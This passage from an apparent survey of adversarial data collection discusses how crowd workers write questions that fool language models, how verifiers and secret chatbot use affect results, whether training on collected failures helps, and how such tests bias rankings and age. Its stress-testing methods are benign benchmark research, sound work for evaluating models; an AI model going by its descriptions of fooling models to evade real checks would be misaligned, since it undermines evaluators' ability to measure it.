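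A model's confidence may help to find wrong official answers too. On the changed questions, the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 to 28 after correction. The model had often been confident about answers that the original exam marked wrong, and many of them were right. In a search for unknown unknowns, a confident error by the model and a mistake in the official answer look the same until someone checks, so the failures that *Beat the Machine* paid most for also need the most careful verification.

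Letting an AI verifier reject apparent failures on its own would be risky, because models often share weaknesses, as the retrained copies in *Beat the AI* showed. Suppose the target model fails on 100 sound questions and the verifier makes the same mistake on 50 of them. If the project discards every question on which the verifier gives the same answer as the target, it loses half of its real failures. Those failures are also more valuable than a single model's quirks, because several models share them.

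A safer arrangement is to let the AI decide only which questions people check first. They should still give their own answers before they see the model's, to avoid anchoring.

*Humanity's Last Exam* uses an AI judge, o3-mini, only to decide whether the tested model's answer means the same thing as the official one. A judge like this should accept a long but correct answer that a word-overlap rule would reject, such as the one about Ada Collis and her ninety pounds. It can't correct a wrong official answer, because it is instructed to treat that answer as correct and not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer.

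### Workers who secretly use language models

Workers may also use AI to do the checking without the researchers' knowledge. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models.

That figure counts only researchers who noticed, so it doesn't show how many workers did it. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen it, possibly because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to answer parts of the survey. The survey also cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and a later study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used one for open-ended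 questions.

The 44 researchers relied mostly on weak signs that workers had used AI. The most common were a style that resembled AI writing and unusually fast work, and 64% mentioned each. About a third had noticed very similar answers from different workers, and the same share had noticed leftover formatting marks. Only five had used automatic detectors, which Velutharambath and colleagues consider unreliable, especially for text that a person has edited. Nine had the clearest evidence, because workers had told them they used AI.

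Most of the 44 had expected the problem, and 31 of them had taken precautions. About two-thirds of these had warned workers not to use AI, and a third had disabled copying and pasting. These measures make cheating less convenient, but a worker can still retype a text or photograph the screen. A warning may also give the idea to someone who hadn't thought of it.

Of the 44 who found suspected AI text, 57% excluded it, 39% rejected the submissions and 39% blocked the workers; some did more than one. Because the signs are unreliable, these penalties will sometimes fall on honest people who write fluently or work fast. Excluding a doubtful text from the data does less harm than refusing to pay for it.

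In a project that collects model failures, the harm from a worker secretly using a chatbot depends on the worker's job. A writer's example still has to fool the target model and satisfy the verifiers, so it can be a real failure even if a chatbot helped write it. But the project has paid for human ideas and may get a less varied collection. It also can't use the example as evidence of what people think of when they try to fool a model.

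If a verifier asks a chatbot for the answer, the project has no independent human judgment. When the chatbot makes the same mistake as the target model, the verifier will reject a real failure as the writer's mistake, and the writer may lose a bonus. Several verifiers who use the same chatbot may also agree on a wrong answer, so high agreement doesn't prove that they worked carefully.

Verifiers who use chatbots are also harder to detect than writers who do. Choosing "valid" or "invalid" leaves no writing style to examine, and a fast answer may just mean that the question was easy. A project could mix in questions that have known answers but that popular chatbots get wrong. A verifier who repeatedly gives the chatbots' wrong answers is either using one or making the same mistakes, and either way is a poor choice for confirming that a model has failed.

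## What the collected failures are good for

Developers can add the collected examples to a model's training data, hoping it will stop making the same kinds of mistake, or set them aside as a test. Training on them has repeatedly improved models' scores on tests built the same way. Researchers disagree about whether it helps with anything else, and controlled experiments have produced conflicting results.

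### A randomised comparison

Adversarial and standard datasets usually come from different workers writing about different texts, so it is hard to say why one trains a better model. To remove these differences, Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool the slightly stronger ELECTRA, and the third saw no model. All three used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers wrote five questions per passage for the same base pay, plus a bonus in the adversarial groups. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

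The researchers also separated trying to fool a model from succeeding. If three of the five questions written against BERT about a passage fooled it, those three went into a "successful" training set, three drawn at random from the same five went into a "mixed" set, and three drawn from the standard group's questions about that passage went into a "standard" set. Each set contained about 11,300 questions on the same passages. Comparing the mixed set with the standard set shows the effect of trying to fool a model, and comparing the successful set with the mixed set shows the effect of keeping only the successes.

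The table gives results for RoBERTa, trained on the three sets from the BERT experiment. Each score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer. The adversarial tests come from *Beat the AI*, and the last column is the simple average over twelve other question-answering datasets.

| Training set | Test written against RoBERTa | Against BERT | Against BiDAF | Twelve other datasets |
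|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 21.9 | 30.2 | 46.3 | 38.0 |
| Mixed | 21.3 | 31.3 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Standard | 12.8 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 43.9 |

Training on either adversarial set clearly helped on the adversarial tests. The gains quoted in the paper, 6.2 to 9.3 points, match its figures for models that also trained on 23,100 older questions. On the other datasets, models trained on either adversarial set did worse than those trained on standard data. Having workers try to fool the model lowered RoBERTa's scores by 1.3 points on average, and keeping only the successful attempts lowered them by another 4.6. For BERT, the losses were 3.0 and 6.7 points.

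The true harm from keeping only the successes is probably larger. The successful set averaged 3.3 questions per passage, so a random draw from the same five questions must have been mostly successful ones too.

Adding the successful questions to existing data could even make a model perform worse. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the twelve datasets after training on the older questions alone. Its average rose to 47.7 when the standard set was added and 47.0 with the mixed set, but fell to 42.2 with the successful set.

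One reason is that the successful set contained fewer ordinary questions. In development sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the successful ones. Questions involving numerical reasoning were more common in the adversarial samples. That may explain why DROP was the main exception among the twelve datasets. RoBERTa scored 38.1 on it after training on the mixed set and 24.4 after training on the standard set. DROP tests numerical reasoning, and its writers also had to come up with questions that a model got wrong.

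Trying to fool BERT made the questions only slightly harder for it. Before any retraining, its F1 score was 45.2 on the mixed questions and 49.1 on the standard ones, compared with 80.5 on the dataset it was trained on. The workers who wrote the standard questions never saw a model, so attempts to fool BERT can't explain most of that drop. The researchers had chosen passages on which BERT had failed at least once, and the new workers may also have marked answers differently from those who worked on the older dataset.

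### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Each adversarial group in that study worked against one fixed model. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when collection continues and the model keeps learning. It used natural language inference with two labels, entailed or not, and only ten passages, so that a few hundred new examples could noticeably change the model.

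Three groups of workers each wrote 550 statements a round for 20 rounds. One group saw no model, one faced a fixed RoBERTa, and one faced a RoBERTa that the researchers retrained after every round. Other workers labelled every statement. The researchers kept a statement only if all three of its labels agreed or if, after two more labels were added, four of the five agreed. For the final test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 statements about the same passages without using a model, and 21 of these were later dropped because too few people labelled them correctly.

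Standard data trained the best model for the first four rounds, but then its advantage disappeared. By round 20, the model trained on the updated-model group's data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data, and the model trained on the fixed-model group's data came in between. The best model reached 84.4%, while people averaged 93.2%.

The adversarial data gave better results although there was less of it. Checking removed 30% of the statements written without a model and 37% of those written against the updated model. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value because further standard examples had almost stopped helping.

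Part of the benefit was specific to RoBERTa, the model the workers had tested. ALBERT, a different model, scored 83.1% when trained on standard data and 85.8% when trained on data from the updated-model group, which is 16% fewer errors.

The benefit was also limited to the ten passages. All three final models scored about the same as the starting model on MNLI and on HANS, which tests whether models rely on shortcuts such as shared words. The experiment shows that many adversarial rounds can improve a model on ordinary statements about familiar texts, but it gives no evidence of improvement on unfamiliar ones.

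*Adversarial NLI* shows a similar pattern. When Nie and colleagues added all three rounds to RoBERTa's training data, its score rose from 32.8% to 53.7% on the adversarial tests but only from 90.6% to 91.0% on MNLI. On test examples from workers whose statements were kept out of the training data, it rose from 33.7% to 49.7%, a gain of 16 points instead of 21. So perhaps a quarter of the overall gain came from learning the habits of particular writers.

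### Why the results disagree

In its comparison without an assistant, *Models in the Loop* found the opposite of the randomised study. Bartolo and colleagues trained ELECTRA on either 2,000 standard or 2,000 adversarial questions and tested it on the same twelve outside datasets. Training on adversarial questions gave better results on all twelve, with an average F1 score of 58.8 against 52.0.

Bartolo and colleagues note that adversarial data has helped most when there is little training data, and their sets were less than a fifth the size of those in the randomised study. But Wallace and colleagues found that standard data was better at first and adversarial data only later, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The totals aren't directly comparable, though, because the examples in the Wallace study covered only ten passages.

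The strength of the model is a more promising explanation. Bartolo and colleagues' workers faced an ELECTRA model already trained on earlier adversarial questions, and only about 37 of the 2,000 new questions were validated model failures. Nearly all of the training set was therefore unsuccessful attempts to fool the model. In the randomised study, such attempts were a minority even of the mixed set, and the more successful attempts a set contained, the worse models trained on it did on outside datasets. Unsuccessful attempts may be the most useful part of adversarial data, but none of these studies tested this directly by training a model on them alone.

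Differences in how the questions were checked probably matter too. Bartolo and colleagues had three people check every question, while Kaushik and colleagues had workers check about a fifth. Wrong answers are especially common among apparent failures. But training on wrong answers should also lower a model's scores on adversarial tests, and there the models trained on the successful set did about as well as those trained on the mixed one. Wrong answers are therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the successful set's poor results elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues published their questions, so someone could recheck the answers and retrain the models.

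The number of collection rounds doesn't explain the difference, because Bartolo and colleagues found an outside benefit after one round and Wallace and colleagues found none after twenty.

Chance may account for some of the 6.8-point lead. Kaushik and colleagues averaged ten training runs for each set, while Bartolo and colleagues report a single score. More than half of the lead comes from three of the twelve datasets. On one of these, SearchQA, adversarial data scored 36.6 and standard data 16.5, but SearchQA scores varied almost as widely among the settings with an assistant. When the researchers added 2,000 SQuAD questions to both training sets, the average lead shrank to 4.0 points.

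Both projects in which training on adversarial data produced the better model kept workers' unsuccessful attempts to cause errors and had people check every example. A developer who saves only the apparent errors and checks few of them is using the procedure that had the worst results on outside data.

### Why a failure rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use

When the examples serve as a test, the percentage of failures can be much higher than the model's error rate in ordinary use, because workers trying to fool the model may write more tricky questions than users do. Suppose that 99% of users' questions are plain and 1% are tricky, and that a model gets 1% of the plain ones and 50% of the tricky ones wrong. Its error rate in ordinary use is then about 1.5%. If 80% of the workers' questions are tricky, the model will get about 40% of their questions wrong.

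One rate can also change without the other. If a new version of the model makes half as many errors on plain questions, the error rate in ordinary use falls from 1.5% to 1.0%, but the workers' success rate stays at about 40%.

In general, the error rate is

w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ,

where e is the model's error rate on each kind of input and w is that kind's share of the total. Workers who look for errors change the shares. A developer who knew both sets of shares could correct for this, but users' questions may include kinds that no worker ever wrote, and for those there would be no error rate to use. A test made only of validated failures contains even less information, because the questions that the target model answered correctly are missing.

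Researchers can still use the workers' success rate to compare models if the workers, pay, number of attempts and checks are the same. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) suggest occasional competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems, alongside frequent testing on ordinary data.

### Tests that favour models with different errors

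Bowman and Dahl object to using the collected failures as the standard test. They argue that finding examples that current models get wrong is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, because a new model can score well by making different errors rather than fewer.

Suppose model A gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and those 100 become the new test. The other models' errors in this example are also hypothetical.

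| Model | Errors on all 1,000 questions | Errors on the 100 that A got wrong | Score on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50% |

B scores far higher than C although it makes twice as many errors overall, because the other 90 questions that B gets wrong aren't in the test. Developers could aim for this result, for instance by avoiding the data that A learned from. Bowman and Dahl add that such a test may omit skills that the task requires but A has already mastered.

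Nie and colleagues' results show how much the choice of target can matter. The three models in the next table were trained on the same data, including every round of *Adversarial NLI*.

| Model | MNLI | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, against RoBERTa | Round 3, against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 89.6% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

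RoBERTa outperforms BERT and XLNet on MNLI and in the first round. In the rounds written against RoBERTa, its lead over BERT almost disappears and XLNet overtakes it. RoBERTa remains at a disadvantage even after training on thousands of examples from those rounds. BERT's score in the first round is probably low because that round was written against BERT, so neither kind of round gives a fair ranking.

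Phang and colleagues could study this more systematically with filtered datasets, because filtering with another model requires no new writers. They filtered four datasets with each of 18 models and compared the rankings before and after. The model used as the filter never rose in the ranking and usually fell several places, except for the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.

Phang and colleagues' evidence that the target model's score drops most is weaker for examples written by people, because only two of the 18 models had served as targets. They recommend comparing many models on such a test and never using the target's own score to show how difficult the test is.

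Some changes in the rankings don't show a bias against the target, because scores on the inference datasets were so close after filtering with strong models that a few examples could change the order. For examples that had divided the original annotators, Phang and colleagues suggest asking a model to predict the split in people's answers, such as 60% "neither" and 40% "definitely correct", instead of only the majority answer.

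### What speaks for difficult tests

Bowman and Dahl's own argument about sample size supports using difficult tests. They estimate that a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. An ordinary test on which models already score 98% therefore has to be very large, and they estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million, even if the annotators worked very fast. Asking people to find failures produces a difficult test with far fewer examples, but it also introduces the biases described above.

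Bowman and Dahl prefer to fix ordinary tests directly, for instance by having experts fill gaps in a dataset that crowd workers wrote, or by paying workers extra to avoid overused words. These methods don't favour models whose errors differ from those of a particular target model. But experts who fill gaps may concentrate on phenomena that researchers already study, a problem that Bowman and Dahl raise about tests written entirely by experts.

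They also worry that selecting failures reduces variety. The experiment by Wallace and colleagues partly answers this. In samples of equal size, the statements written against the updated model contained 4,300 distinct words, compared with 4,000 for those written without a model, and they resembled one another slightly less. But they were also longer, averaging 12.1 words instead of 10.1, and longer statements contain more distinct words. Statements written against the fixed model resembled one another slightly more than those written without a model, so any gain in variety may depend on updating the model.

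The labels of the adversarial statements were also harder to guess without the passage. A model that saw only the statement guessed the label correctly 75.4% of the time when the writers had seen no model, and 69.7% when they had faced the updated model. The data improved, but a model whose errors differ from the target's still has an advantage.

### What kinds of failure people found

Collected failures can also help developers understand what is difficult for a model. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) sorts the 3,200 development examples of *Adversarial NLI* by the reasoning a person needs to find the right label. An example can require several kinds of reasoning. One linguist did most of the sorting by hand, which took several hundred hours.

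| Reasoning required | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic inference, such as negation, comparison and idioms | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Working out who or what a phrase refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Wordplay, rearranged sentences and unstated implications | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Outside facts and judgments of plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

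Examples about numbers became less common in the third round, as Nie and colleagues had also seen in smaller samples. This seems to be because the sources changed. Numbers mattered in 39.7% of the Wikipedia examples across all three rounds, which implies that they mattered in about 40% of the third round's 200 Wikipedia examples, the same share as before. They mattered in only 3.5% of the fiction examples added in that round.

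The increase in basic inference between the first two rounds is better evidence of a change in what fooled the model, because both rounds used only Wikipedia. But it doesn't show that the stronger model's error rate was highest on basic inference. The development examples are all failures, so a kind of reasoning may be common among them because workers tried it often. Finding the model's error rate for each kind would also require classifying the attempts it got right.

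The categories also help separate useful failures from less useful ones. Williams and colleagues found examples that depended on the current year, contained spelling mistakes or could reasonably have more than one label. The linguist disagreed with the official label on between 2% and 3.5% of the examples in each round. If a new model fails mainly on examples like these, a developer has less reason to retrain it than if it fails on negation.

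### Whether people still do better

A failure remains adversarial only as long as people can do better than models. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* turns this condition into a measure called AdvScore. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each participant and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The chance that a participant answers correctly is

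1 / (1 + exp(−γ(β − θ))),

where β is the participant's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ describes how strongly the result depends on skill. The participant can be a person or a model.

For each question, the researchers take the chance for a typical skilled person and subtract the chance for a typical skilled model. "Skilled" means above the average of one's own group. If this difference is μ, the question's score is

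μ(1 + κ) / (1 + δ).

Here κ is a bonus for questions that separate skilled from unskilled participants, equal to 1 − exp(−γ). The discount δ measures how much the best human participants differ in their estimated chances of answering correctly. For example, if a question has a difficulty of 0.5 and a γ of 2, and the typical skilled person and model have skills of 1.0 and 0.2, the person has a 73% chance of answering correctly and the model 35%, so μ is 0.38. With a δ of 0.05, the question scores about 0.67. A dataset's score is the average over its questions, and a negative score means models do better than people.

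An ambiguous question should score close to zero. If someone asks for "a capital of Georgia" and the official answer is Tbilisi, a participant who answers Atlanta isn't less skilled. Because skill makes little difference, γ is close to zero. Everyone's estimated chance is then close to one half, which makes μ close to zero. The paper uses the discount to penalise ambiguity, but δ is also close to zero here, so the score stays low because μ is small.

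The researchers applied the measure to four datasets, using ten models released up to 2024. AdvQA, a set of 182 questions they had collected from trivia writers, scored 0.31, and the quiz questions from *Trick Me If You Can* scored 0.13. FM2, a set of claims to fact-check, scored −0.07, and Bamboogle, a set of general-knowledge questions that take two steps to answer, scored −0.21.

These scores also depend on who answered the questions. Crowd workers and teams of trivia experts answered the AdvQA questions, but only crowd workers answered those in Bamboogle. Asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one of them wrote "No idea". Bamboogle would probably have scored higher if experts had answered it.

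### How quickly the tests age

The same paper recalculated the scores for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding models as they appeared. *Trick Me If You Can* started with the highest score, which then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle had negative scores from 2022 on. AdvQA's score declined least, but the models of 2026 are much stronger than those in the study, so people's lead on it has probably shrunk or disappeared. Because the measure uses the average skill of the better models, a dataset can keep a positive score after the best model has overtaken people.

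Tests become easier for newer models partly because developers train on similar examples. The ELECTRA model that workers tried to fool in *Models in the Loop* had been trained on questions collected for *Beat the AI*. The original targets had failed every question in the three tests from that earlier paper, but ELECTRA had F1 scores of 77.6% on the test written against BiDAF, 71.5% on the one against BERT and 63.2% on the one against RoBERTa. The test written against RoBERTa, the strongest of the original targets, was still the hardest.

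General progress in models has the same effect. Leading models scored below 10% on *Humanity's Last Exam* and, less than two years later, about 80% on its refined version, though the two sets of questions differ.

An old test can still show whether a new model has lost an ability, which is why Kiela and colleagues recommended testing on the examples from every round. The test is useful for this even though most models now pass, because a developer only needs to investigate if the score drops.
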